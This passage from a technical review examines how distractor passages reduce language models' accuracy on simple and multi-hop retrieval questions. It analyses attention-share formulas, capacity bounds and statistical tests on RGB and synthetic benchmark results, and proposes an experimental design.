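HotpotQA scores also fell more than scores on the other sets in that first step for Llama-3.1-8B (22.5 points, against 12.5 to 14.5) and Qwen3-Next-80B (14, against 4 to 7). For the other two models, TriviaQA scores fell the most. Each score comes from 200 questions and has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

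The comparison also depends on the type of weak distractor. When Gao and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages instead of the repeated sentence, HotpotQA accuracy fell from 70% to 49% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 90% to 69% for Qwen3-Next-80B, even before they added hard distractors. On Natural Questions, the same change lowered Llama's accuracy by 4.5 points and left Qwen's unchanged. The first 10% of hard distractors then lowered HotpotQA accuracy from its reduced starting point by only 5.5 points for Llama and 2 for Qwen, compared with 16.5 and 9.5 on Natural Questions. HotpotQA was therefore more sensitive than Natural Questions to random passages, but less sensitive to the hard distractors added afterwards.

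A likely reason is that when the rest of the input is about grass and sky, the model can identify the relevant passage without using the question. Min and colleagues found a similar shortcut, in which only one of the passages was about an animal. When the other passages also come from Wikipedia, the model needs the question to identify the right one, and many HotpotQA questions don't name the subject of the passage that contains the answer.

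None of this tests whether gold passages compete with each other, because Gao and colleagues treat every question as having a single gold passage, even in HotpotQA.

Accuracy also depends less on attention than the formula suggests. In the calculation above, making 1% of the distractors hard cuts the gold passage's share of attention from 83% to 49%, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 87% to 85.5%. Presumably a model can use a passage well until the passage's share gets low. Gao and colleagues also tried sharpening the softmax by dividing all the logits by 0.9, which should favor the gold passage, but accuracy got worse at every noise level. They think the model had learned to work with the normal setting, but giving the gold passage more attention in this way was still not enough to improve the answers.

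### Adding a second gold passage

The formula extends to a question with two gold passages. Suppose each gold passage has a weight of 1 and the distractors have a combined weight of W. A single gold passage then gets 1/(1 + W) of the attention, while each of two gold passages gets 1/(2 + W).

| Distractor weight W | One gold passage | Each of two gold passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
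| 4 | 1/5 | 1/6 |

The second gold passage lowers the attention each one starts with, as the idea of mutual noise suggests. But it also makes the later losses smaller, because each gold passage already shares attention with the other. When W rises from 1 to 4, a lone gold passage loses 30 percentage points of attention, or 60% of what it had, while each of two gold passages loses 17 points, or 50%.

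This assumes that the two gold passages draw equal attention, but the difference may be large. During the search for the MVP of the 2022 Super Bowl, the passage about Mahomes may draw only as much attention as any other hard distractor. With a logit gap of 2.5, its weight would be e^(−2.5) ≈ 0.08. At W = 1, the Kupp passage's share would fall only from 0.50 to 0.48. Mutual noise is substantial in this model only if the other gold passage draws much more attention than ordinary hard distractors.

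The two passages may not compete for attention at the same time, because a transformer computes attention separately for each head and each new token. It could attend mainly to the Kupp passage while writing "Cooper Kupp" and to the Mahomes passage while writing "Patrick Mahomes", or use different heads for the two. Chain questions leave less flexibility when the model has to answer immediately, since it needs the first fact before it can look for the second and can't write out intermediate steps.

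Mutual noise in effect moves each part of a complex question further along the curve of accuracy against noise that simple questions follow. Further noise will then reduce accuracy more for the complex question than for a simple one if the curve gets steeper as noise grows, and less if the curve flattens out.

### Why some curves steepen and others flatten

RGB and the experiments of Gao and colleagues have curves of opposite shapes, and this seems to come from what the distractors replace. In RGB, each distractor displaces one of the five gold passages that a simple question starts with. If r is the noise ratio and each distractor has weight w relative to a gold passage, the gold passages' combined share of attention is

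(1 − r) / (1 − r + rw).

With w = 0.2, the share is 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.77 and 0.56 at noise ratios of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The share falls faster at each step, as it does whenever w is below 1. The first distractors have little effect because several strong gold passages remain. ChatGPT's accuracy on RGB's simple English questions also fell slowly at first and then steeply.

Repetition could produce the same shape without any competition for attention. Suppose the model misses a fact 24% of the time when it appears in one passage, and each extra gold passage gives it another independent chance to find the fact. Its accuracy would be 76% with one gold passage, 94% with two and 99% with three. ChatGPT's actual scores improved more slowly, to 90% with two and 94% with three, perhaps because a question that confuses the model in one passage often confuses it in another. In both cases, most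 of the loss occurs when the number of gold passages falls from two to one.

Gao and colleagues keep one gold passage in each input and replace weak distractors with hard ones. The first hard distractors draw a lot of attention away from the gold passage because they are its only serious competition. Hard distractors added later mostly draw attention away from other hard distractors.

Mutual noise should therefore have opposite effects in the two designs. In RGB, it should make complex questions lose more as the noise ratio rises, because it moves them towards the steep end of the curve. If w = 0.2 and each half's gold passages count as ordinary distractors for the other half, raising the nominal ratio from 0 to 0.4 lowers the gold share from 1 to 0.88 for a simple question. For the two halves of a complex question, the share falls from 0.88 to 0.77 and from 0.77 to 0.56. Adding a second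 gold passage to Gao and colleagues' inputs would make the gold share start lower and then fall less, so mutual noise could not be ruled out if complex questions lost no more than simple ones in such a test.

### Limited capacity

Wan and colleagues argue that a complex question can require more information than a model can handle in a single response. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Entropy is zero if the answer is certain, and log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits if 1,024 answers are equally likely.

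Let A be the correct answer, Q the question, C the passages and other context, and Y everything the model writes in response. Wan and colleagues define the task's information demand as β = H(A | Q, C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once one has the question and the context. The model's capacity, M, is the entropy of its output, H(Y). Their argument combines two standard results. An output cannot carry more information about the answer than its own entropy, so at least β − M bits of uncertainty remain after the model has responded. And by Fano's inequality, a known limit on guessing, anyone who still has a lot of uncertainty about the answer must be wrong a certain share of the time. Together these give

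h(Acc) + (1 − Acc) log₂(N − 1) ≥ β − M,

where Acc is accuracy, N is the number of possible answers, and h(Acc) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability, which is never more than 1 bit. If all the answers are about equally likely, the limit simplifies to

Acc ≤ (M + 1) / β

whenever β is greater than M + 1. With a demand of 10 bits and a capacity of 4, for example, accuracy can be at most 50%. Below the threshold, the formula allows perfect accuracy. Above it, the limit drops quickly, and Wan and colleagues call this the "accuracy cliff".

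To apply this to chain questions, they assume that demand grows with the number of hops, h, and the length of the context in tokens, L:

β = β₀ + αLγ^(h − 1).

Here β₀ is a fixed burden, α is the burden each token adds, and γ is the factor by which each extra hop multiplies α. Wan and colleagues assume this formula for how difficulty grows and do not derive it from the definition of entropy.

If the theory is right, noise should hurt complex questions sooner than simple ones. For Qwen3-14B reasoning step by step, the best fit was α = 0.01, γ = 2.076, β₀ = 0 and M = 131. With these values, the cliff comes at 13,200 tokens for one-hop questions, about 6,400 for two-hop questions and about 1,500 for four-hop questions. Doubling the input from 5,000 to 10,000 tokens leaves the limit for one-hop questions at 100% but lowers the limit for two-hop questions from 100% to 64%. Chen and colleagues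 described the same pattern for parallel questions rather than chains.

### If the passages settle the answer

However, β is zero for a normal question of this kind. If the passages contain the facts needed to work out the answer, the question and context together leave no uncertainty about it. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero or negative, so 100% accuracy is allowed whatever the model's capacity. This applies to the synthetic questions Wan and colleagues wrote to test their theory, since each has a definite answer in its context.

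Their appendix comes closest to addressing this objection. It argues that when the context includes many distractors of the right type, such as other names or dates, each candidate "remains nearly equally plausible", so β is close to log₂ N. But H(A | Q, C) measures the uncertainty that remains given the text, not how hard the text is to understand. If the passages show which date is right, a hundred wrong dates do not make it uncertain. The appendix's argument may instead describe how the input looks to a reader who has not worked out which facts connect.

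The appendix defines capacity as the entropy of the output given the question and context, which is zero for a model that always gives the same response to the same input. If β were really 10 bits, such a model could hardly ever be right, yet models run this way answer many questions correctly.

The proof of the bound relies on the ordinary definition of uncertainty, under which processing a text cannot add information about the answer. Measuring uncertainty for a reader with limited computing power would fit the intuition better, but the bound would then need a new proof, because working through the text can make the answer easier for such a reader to predict.

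The accuracy scores roughly follow the predicted curves, but a fitted capacity of 131 is not a measurement of 131 bits. Only the ratio of M + 1 to β affects the limit, so multiplying M + 1, α and β₀ by the same number gives exactly the same fit. The fit shows that an equation with four adjustable numbers can describe how accuracy falls with hops and length, but compounding or competition for attention might produce similar curves.

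The appendix also states that removing distractors brings γ down to about 1, but this result seems to come from a different method on the same noisy inputs. The fitted value of 1.05 is in a row labeled "w/o D.", which elsewhere in the paper means the question-answering method without the step that breaks questions into parts. If removing distractors did lower γ to about 1, that would mean extra hops hurt performance mainly because of noise, which would be important evidence for the claim about complex questions.

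### How far transformers can combine facts

Other researchers have proved that models are limited in how they can combine facts, even when the input fully determines the answer. They study function composition, an abstract version of a two-step chain question. The input contains two complete lookup tables, g and f, and an item x, and the model must find f(g(x)). In the Namibia example, g would list every country's first president and f every president's successor.

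*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single transformer layer cannot do this reliably if

H(d + 1)s < n log₂ n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the model's internal lists of numbers, s the number of bits used for each number, and n the number of entries in each table. A single layer has to gather information from both tables at the same time, before it knows which entry of f it will need. To be safe, it would have to carry the whole of f, which takes about n log₂ n bits.

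This limit is loose for realistic inputs. With 32 heads, 4,096 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the left-hand side is about 2.1 million, so the theorem rules out composition only for tables with more than about 124,000 entries, while a RAG system's input might contain 20 passages. Modern models also have dozens of layers, and a later layer can use an earlier layer's output.

Limits are much harder to prove for transformers with several layers. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) notes that such transformers can simulate a class of circuits whose limits mathematicians do not know how to prove. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) nevertheless proves a bound for a longer chain of functions, by treating the layers as rounds of communication between players who each hold part of the input. These results may not apply to ordinary questions. *On the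 Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a similar limit for another type of network, but notes that the bound does not carry over to every task with several steps, because rewriting a task as lookup tables may make the input exponentially larger.

Experiments with small networks suggest that training matters at least as much as capacity. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave language models pairs of statements such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C", and asked for A's grandson. The models could answer when the input described one family, but guessed between the two possible grandsons when it also described a second, unrelated family.

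Guo and colleagues then trained a three-layer transformer on inputs with five such chains. For about the first 400 training steps, it learned to recognize the ends of chains but picked one at random, which would be right 20% of the time. After about 800 steps, it abruptly reached nearly perfect accuracy. The trained network used its first layer to link each item to the one before it, its second to find the middle of the right chain, and its third to find the end. The network's size had not changed, so a lack of capacity could not have caused its earlier random choices. A little extra training also taught the full-sized language models to ignore the wrong chains.

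The network's method uses one layer for each hop, plus one to set up the links. Longer chains could therefore run out of layers if the model has to answer immediately, although more efficient methods exist in theory. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer from memory, with no passages and no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. If each hop had the same chance of success, 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three. Harder facts in the three-hop questions may explain part of the gap, but distractors cannot, since the input had none.

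## How to test whether complex questions lose more

On RGB's complex English questions, ChatGPT answered 55 of 100 correctly without distractors and 34 of 100 at a noise ratio of 0.4. A different hundred questions would have given somewhat different scores, so a statistical test is used to estimate how often chance alone would produce a drop this large. Testing whether complex questions lose more also requires comparing this drop with the drop on simple questions.

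### One drop in accuracy

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. The model's test score is an estimate of its true accuracy over the whole pool. The null hypothesis is that this true accuracy is the same with and without distractors.

The two-proportion test divides the observed drop by its standard error, which is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, p̄ is their average, and each rests on n questions,

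z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n).

Here p̄ is 0.445, the standard error is 0.070, and z is 0.21/0.070 ≈ 3.0. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis itself is true. For z = 3.0, the p-value is about 0.003. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96.

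A confidence interval is often more useful, because it shows how big the drop might be. The 95% interval here is 21 ± 13 points, or roughly 8 to 34. If someone repeated the study many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true drop.

These formulas assume that chance errors follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval for a single accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. With very few questions, the interval can be badly wrong. For example, a model that gets everything right receives an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were certain to be 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects for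 this, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 100 questions and a p-value of 0.003, the choice of method hardly matters, but it can determine whether a result close to 0.05 counts as significant.

### The same questions under two conditions

The two-proportion test treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. In a noise experiment, the model usually answers the same questions twice, once with few distractors and once with many, so the answers are paired. We learn nothing about the effect of noise from questions that are easy enough to answer correctly with any amount of noise, or too hard to answer even with little.

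McNemar's test therefore uses only the questions on which the result changed. Here is an invented example with the same totals as ChatGPT's:

| | Correct with noise | Wrong with noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct without noise** | 30 | 25 |
| **Wrong without noise** | 4 | 41 |

Noise spoiled 25 answers and rescued 4. If it had no effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, like heads and tails. With b answers spoiled and c rescued,

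z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 21 / √29 ≈ 3.9.

The p-value is about 0.0001, compared with 0.003 from the unpaired test on the same totals. When only a few answers change, one can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead of using the formula. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) does this when fewer than ten answers have changed.

McNemar's test needs answers that are simply right or wrong. For scores with partial credit, such as token F1, researchers can use the paired bootstrap:

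1. Draw questions at random from the test, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take both of its scores, with and without noise, and compute the average drop.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting drops is the confidence interval.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) tested the paired bootstrap and four versions of McNemar's test on simulated data with 500 questions. All five gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as they should, though the exact version of McNemar's test missed slightly more real effects than the standard one. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small tests, so the bootstrap is safer with several hundred questions than with a few dozen.

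### How many questions it takes

A test can also miss a real effect. Its power is the probability of getting a significant result when the true effect has a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For an unpaired test, the smallest drop that gives this much power is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With accuracy near 50%, this comes to 20 points for 100 questions and 11 points for 300. With accuracy near 90%, where scores vary less, it comes to 12 and 7 points. RGB has 100 complex questions with scores around 50% and 300 simple ones with scores around 90%, so it can detect a much smaller drop on simple questions than on complex ones.

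Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on public leaderboards and found that the paired calculation needed fewer questions than the unpaired one in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. The factor depends on how strongly the two sets of answers are correlated. The correlation may well be higher for one model under two noise ratios than for two different models, but someone would have to measure it.

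Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Scoring several answers to each question and averaging the scores reduces this source of error, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The ten scores must be averaged into one per question, because treating them as ten separate questions makes the results look far more certain than they are. Miller also advises against setting the model to always pick its most likely word just to reduce this randomness, since that changes the model's behavior and can increase the variation between questions.

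Questions that share passages cause a similar problem. If a model misreads a passage, it may miss every question that depends on it, so ten questions about one passage can carry little more information than a single question. The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per passage and ρ is the correlation between their results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on math problems that come in many variants of the same template. A score based on 100 problems from 100 templates typically varied by 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the standard 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

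Miller recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the adjusted standard errors were three times as large as the ordinary ones. With few clusters, though, even the adjusted errors are too small. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly. Bowyer and colleagues instead fit a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, and in their simulations only this model gave reliable intervals at every size.

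Clustering also matters for comparisons. Kotawala compared two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and allowing for this raised the number of questions needed to 13,621. An effect of noise could depend just as heavily on a few topics.

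Finally, a study that makes more comparisons produces more false alarms on average. RGB has six models, two languages and, counting both question types, six noise ratios above zero, which makes 72 possible comparisons with the clean condition. If noise had no effect, three or four of them would still come out significant at the 0.05 threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides that threshold by the number of comparisons. Kotawala calculates that for 40 comparisons, this raises the required z from 1.96 to 3.23 and roughly doubles the number of questions needed. Holm's method is somewhat less strict, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the share of false alarms among the significant results rather than the chance of getting even one. Choosing a single main comparison in advance avoids most of the problem.

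### Testing RGB's drops again

Chen and colleagues give two noise-ratio thresholds, 0.8 for simple questions and 0.4 for complex ones, but do not name the test they used to set them. The calculations below use ChatGPT's published English scores and do not appear in their paper.

Each row compares one noise ratio with the clean condition. The last column gives the lowest and highest z that McNemar's test could produce, given the published totals.

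| Question type and noise ratio | Correct answers | Unpaired z | Possible paired z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 0.2 | 289 → 284 of 300 | 1.0 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Simple, 0.4 | 289 → 282 of 300 | 1.3 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Simple, 0.6 | 289 → 270 of 300 | 3.1 | 3.0 to 4.4 |
| Simple, 0.8 | 289 → 228 of 300 | 7.2 | 6.7 to 7.8 |
| Complex, 0.2 | 55 → 51 of 100 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| Complex, 0.4 | 55 → 34 of 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 to 4.6 |

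The drop on simple questions is significant at 0.6 (p ≈ 0.002) as well as at 0.8. The drop on complex questions at 0.4 is also significant, as Chen and colleagues reported.

McNemar's test would need the result for every question, because the totals do not show how many answers changed. At a noise ratio of 0.4, ChatGPT got seven fewer simple questions right. If noise made seven right answers wrong and corrected none, the exact p-value is 0.016. If it made 18 wrong and corrected 11, the drop is far from significant. The per-question results could therefore show that accuracy on simple questions also fell significantly at 0.4, as it did on complex questions. The other conclusions about significance would not change. At 0.2, neither drop could be significant, because the exact test would give p-values of at least 0.06 even if noise corrected no answers.

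Chen and colleagues may have compared each noise ratio with the one before it. For ChatGPT, this reproduces their pattern. On simple questions, z is 1.8 between noise ratios of 0.4 and 0.6 and 4.6 between 0.6 and 0.8. On complex questions, it is 2.4 between 0.2 and 0.4. However, their example for simple questions is the whole fall from 96.33% to 76.00%, rather than the fall between two adjacent ratios.

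The ratio at which a drop becomes significant also depends on the number of questions. With the same percentages but only 100 simple questions, z at a ratio of 0.6 would be 1.8, and the first significant drop would come at 0.8. With thousands of questions, it would probably come at 0.2. Differences between these thresholds therefore reflect the size of the question sets as much as the effect of noise.

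### Significant here, not there

Even with equal numbers of questions, a significant drop on complex questions and a non-significant one on simple questions would not show that the two drops differ. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, point out that changes in significance are often not significant themselves. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) shows that this can happen even when the p-values are far apart, using the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would dismiss the first result and regard the second as strong evidence. Yet the z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81, and the standard error of their difference is √2, so they are only about 1.1 standard errors apart.

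Researchers often make the mistake of concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, reviewed 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers needed to compare two effects. The researchers tested the difference in 78 of these and made the mistake in the other 79. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the proper test would have been significant in about a third of those 79 articles, so the conclusion was not always wrong.

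The proper test is for an interaction, which here means that the effect of noise differs between simple and complex questions. In percentage points,

extra loss = (drop on complex questions) − (drop on simple questions).

Its standard error combines the uncertainty of all four scores:

SE = √(sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four scores).

As the noise ratio rose from 0 to 0.4, ChatGPT lost 21.0 points on complex questions and 2.3 on simple ones. The extra loss is 18.7 points, with a standard error of 7.1 (z ≈ 2.6, p ≈ 0.008, 95% interval 5 to 33 points). The value of z could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.5 depending on how the answers pair up, but the result would be significant across that range. In this sense, Chen and colleagues were right about ChatGPT, although their own comparison did not show it.

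The evidence is weaker for the other models. Across the twelve combinations of model and language, the extra loss ranges from 2 to 19 points, but in an unpaired test it is significant only for ChatGPT, Vicuna and Qwen in English, and for none of the six models in Chinese. With a Bonferroni correction for twelve tests, significance requires z above 2.87, and no result reaches it. All twelve results go in the same direction, but this is not strong evidence because the models in each language answered the same questions, so a quirk of the question set could affect all of them.

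RGB is also too small for this purpose. The extra loss would have to be about 20 points for the test to have 80% power, and only ChatGPT's extra loss comes close to that. When power is low, effects that reach significance tend to be overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have reached it. Detecting an extra loss of 10 points with unpaired data like ChatGPT's would require around 440 questions of each type.

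### When the scale decides the answer

All of this measures losses in percentage points, and other measures give different answers. Here is how ChatGPT's English results changed between noise ratios of 0 and 0.4:

| Measure | Simple questions | Complex questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in percentage points | 2.3 | 21 |
| Share of correct answers lost | 2% | 38% |
| Fall in the odds of a correct answer | 40% | 58% |
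| Increase in the number of errors | 64% | 47% |

Simple questions suffered more when measured by the relative increase in errors. Errors rose by about 64% on simple questions, from 11 to 18, and by about 47% on complex ones, from 45 to 66.

The odds are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, p/(1 − p), and statisticians usually work with their logarithm, the log-odds. ChatGPT's odds fell from 26.3 to 15.7 on simple questions and from 1.2 to 0.5 on complex ones. On the log-odds scale, the extra loss on complex questions is 0.35 (standard error 0.49), so z ≈ 0.7, far from significant. The most favorable pairing of the answers would raise z only to 1.3. Across the twelve combinations of model and language, none of the extra losses is significant on this scale, and in seven the simple questions lost more.

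The 95% interval for ChatGPT is too wide to show that noise affects both types of question equally. At one end of the interval, the factor by which noise cut the odds of a correct answer was 3.7 times as large for complex questions as for simple ones. At the other end, it was only about half as large.

Percentage points and log-odds can give different results because simple questions start near 100% accuracy. If noise lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.7 on every question, accuracy falls from 96% to 92% on an easy set but from 55% to 38% on a hard one. The hard set loses about four times as many points.

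Psychologists have long known about this problem from memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argues that the probability of a correct response matters only as a measure of some underlying quantity, such as the strength of a memory. Interpreting an interaction therefore requires first specifying how that quantity translates into correct responses. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, restate Loftus's distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable interactions. An interaction is interpretable if two effects that simply add up could not produce it, whatever the relation between the measure and the underlying quantity. Otherwise, it may arise only because the measure stretches some differences and compresses others.

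The paper's subtitle is "The smallest effect in a 2 × 2 ANOVA is always uninterpretable". ANOVA, or analysis of variance, splits results like these into an effect of each factor and an interaction between them. In ChatGPT's English scores, simple and complex questions differ by 51 points on average, noise has an average effect of 12 points, and the interaction, measured in the same way, is 9 points. The interaction is the smallest of the three, so putting the scores on a different scale can remove it.

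The interaction would be much harder to explain away if both types of question started from the same accuracy. If both started at 75%, and noise lowered accuracy to 65% on simple questions and 50% on complex ones, the loss would be larger for complex questions on any sensible scale. Researchers could match the starting accuracies by choosing harder simple questions, perhaps about obscure people or from badly written passages. They would have to choose the questions using one run and measure accuracy in another, because a model misses some questions in the first run only by chance.

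Without matched starting points, the right scale depends on what one wants to know:

- A company deciding whether to clean up its search results cares about how many extra wrong answers its users will get. Percentage points measure this directly, and on this scale complex questions did lose more in RGB.
- Someone who wants to know whether noise makes complex questions harder by a larger amount, allowing for where they started, should use log-odds. There is no good evidence of this in RGB.
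- Compounding is about multiplying probabilities, so the natural comparison is the share of correct answers that survives the noise.

Log-odds can also hide the effect of compounding when accuracy is high. In the earlier example, where noise lowers the probability of finding each fact from 0.95 to 0.85, the log-odds fall by almost the same amount for one fact (1.21) as for two (1.27). At these accuracies, compounding alone could easily explain a significant interaction in percentage points, but probably not one in log-odds.

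### Testing against compounding

If the model finds each of two facts with probability p, compounding predicts an accuracy of p², but ChatGPT scored far below this even without distractors. Suppose that it combined the facts correctly with some fixed probability c, whatever the noise. Accuracy is then c × p², and the share of correct answers that survives the noise is

(c × p²_noisy) / (c × p²_clean) = (p_noisy / p_clean)².

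Because c cancels out, this prediction does not depend on the poor starting score.

At the nominal noise ratios, ChatGPT's accuracy on simple questions fell from 0.963 to 0.940. Compounding predicts that 95% of the correct answers to complex questions should survive, but only 34 of 55 (62%) did. Testing the difference between the logarithms of these two shares gives z ≈ 2.5 and p ≈ 0.01. Compounding alone therefore does not explain ChatGPT's drop on complex questions, provided that each half of a complex question is about as hard as a simple question at the same nominal ratio.

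But that condition probably fails in RGB, where the effective noise ratios, which count passages about the other half as distractors, go from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.8. The predicted share of surviving answers is then

(0.90 × 0.76) / (0.94 × 0.90) = 0.81.

After adjustment for the effective noise ratio, the observed 62% is still lower, but the extra loss is not statistically significant (z ≈ 1.6, p ≈ 0.11).

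These results are too imprecise to show that the effective ratio explains the drop. The 95% interval for the ratio of the observed share to the predicted share runs from 0.55 to 1.07, so ChatGPT may have kept nearly all the correct answers that the calculation predicts, or little more than half of them. A paired test could also change the conclusion, since z might be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 if the per-question results were available. A study would need about 350 complex questions to have a good chance of detecting a gap as large as the one observed.

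The significant result at the nominal ratio doesn't establish mutual noise either, because the loss of gold passages could explain it instead. ChatGPT might also have become worse at combining facts as noise increased, in which case c was not fixed. Another possibility is that the halves of RGB's complex questions are harder than its simple questions. For example, a question about the 2022 and 2023 Super Bowls asks for an older result that news articles from 2023 mention less often.

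### A design that would answer the question

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by asking for the same facts separately and together. They could take several hundred pairs of facts, such as the Super Bowl MVPs of 2022 and 2023, and write one question about each fact and a third about both. For a chain question, the second separate question would include the answer to the first, as in "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"

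All three questions should come with the same passages in the same order. The input would contain one gold passage for each fact at every noise level, and only the distractors would change. The model would answer each question several times at each level. A grader would mark the two parts of the joint answer separately to show whether a wrong answer left out a fact or mixed up the two.

The baseline is the share of pairs for which the model gets both separate questions right. Unlike p², it includes any tendency of the two facts to be easy or hard together, so it doesn't require assuming that errors are independent. With several runs, the baseline is the product of the two success rates within each pair, averaged over all pairs. For example, if the model with few distractors gets both separate questions right for 85% of the pairs and the joint question right for 68%, the ratio of joint accuracy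 to the baseline is 0.8. If more noise lowers these figures to 60% and 48%, the ratio is still 0.8, and accuracy on the joint questions has fallen no more than compounding predicts. If it lowers them to 60% and 36%, the ratio falls to 0.6, and joint accuracy has fallen more than compounding predicts.

A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the change in this ratio. Each draw should include a whole pair of facts with all its questions, noise levels and runs. If several pairs share passages, the draw should include the whole group.

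For a fuller analysis, researchers can fit a mixed-effects logistic model. For pair i it takes the form

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁·noise + β₂·joint + β₃·(noise × joint) + uᵢ + vᵢ·noise,

where "joint" is 1 for the joint question and 0 for the separate ones. The term uᵢ allows some pairs to be easier than others, and vᵢ allows noise to affect some pairs more than others. Without these two terms, the model would treat answers about the same passages as independent and produce intervals that are too narrow. The clustered Bayesian model of Bowyer and colleagues works on a similar principle, with a separate accuracy for each group of questions.

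The coefficient β₃ is the interaction on the log-odds scale. It measures whether noise adds more difficulty to joint questions than to separate ones, but the ratio above is still the right measure of compounding. Before the experiment, the researchers should state whether β₃ or the ratio will be their main result, and at which noise levels.

An extra loss in this design would not show that gold passages interfere with each other, because each separate question also comes with the other fact's gold passage. If that passage misleads the model, it lowers the baseline too. To measure this interference directly, researchers would ask the separate questions again, replacing the other fact's gold passage with an ordinary distractor of the same length. If accuracy rises, the gold passage was doing more harm than the distractor.

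## Experiments that vary the number of facts and the noise together

Wan and colleagues tested their capacity theory on synthetic questions. They generated 300 chains of sentences from patterns such as "person A wrote book B", using invented names of people and companies so that a model could not answer from memory. Each chain yielded four questions, needing one, two, three and four hops. Each question appeared in inputs of six lengths, from 500 to 10,000 tokens, giving 300 questions for each of the 24 combinations of hops and length. The inputs contained the needed sentences, generic filler, and hard distractors, which repeated the pattern of a needed sentence with different names.

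The table gives Qwen3-14B's average F1 with inputs of 500, 4,000 and 10,000 tokens, when it answered immediately and when it first reasoned step by step.

| Hops | Immediate answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.97 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.78 / 0.54 / 0.18 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.97 / 0.72 / 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.26 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.49 / 0.09 |

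When it answered immediately, the model lost 9 points on one-hop questions and 60 on two-hop questions. These losses are hard to compare because the starting scores differed. Even with the shortest input, the model scored only 0.78 on two-hop questions, and it lost just 26 points on four-hop questions because it had started with only 26. The share of the score that the model kept is a better measure here. If it combined facts equally well at every length, compounding the one-hop loss would leave 83% of its two-hop score (0.91²), but it kept only 23%.

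With step-by-step reasoning, all four scores were between 0.97 and 1.00 at 500 tokens, but at 10,000 tokens they ranged from 0.96 down to 0.09. One-hop and two-hop questions were still level at 4,000 tokens. Beyond that, one-hop questions lost 3 points and two-hop questions lost 23. Because they started level, two-hop questions lost more however the loss is measured. Scores this close to the maximum can hide differences in difficulty, though, so the two-hop questions may have been closer to failing all along.

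### More than compounding predicts

At 10,000 tokens, with step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-14B scored 0.96 on one-hop questions and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.87. The compounding prediction for each model is its one-hop score raised to the power of the number of hops.

| Model | Hops | Predicted | Observed | Excess loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 61 |
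| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 29 |
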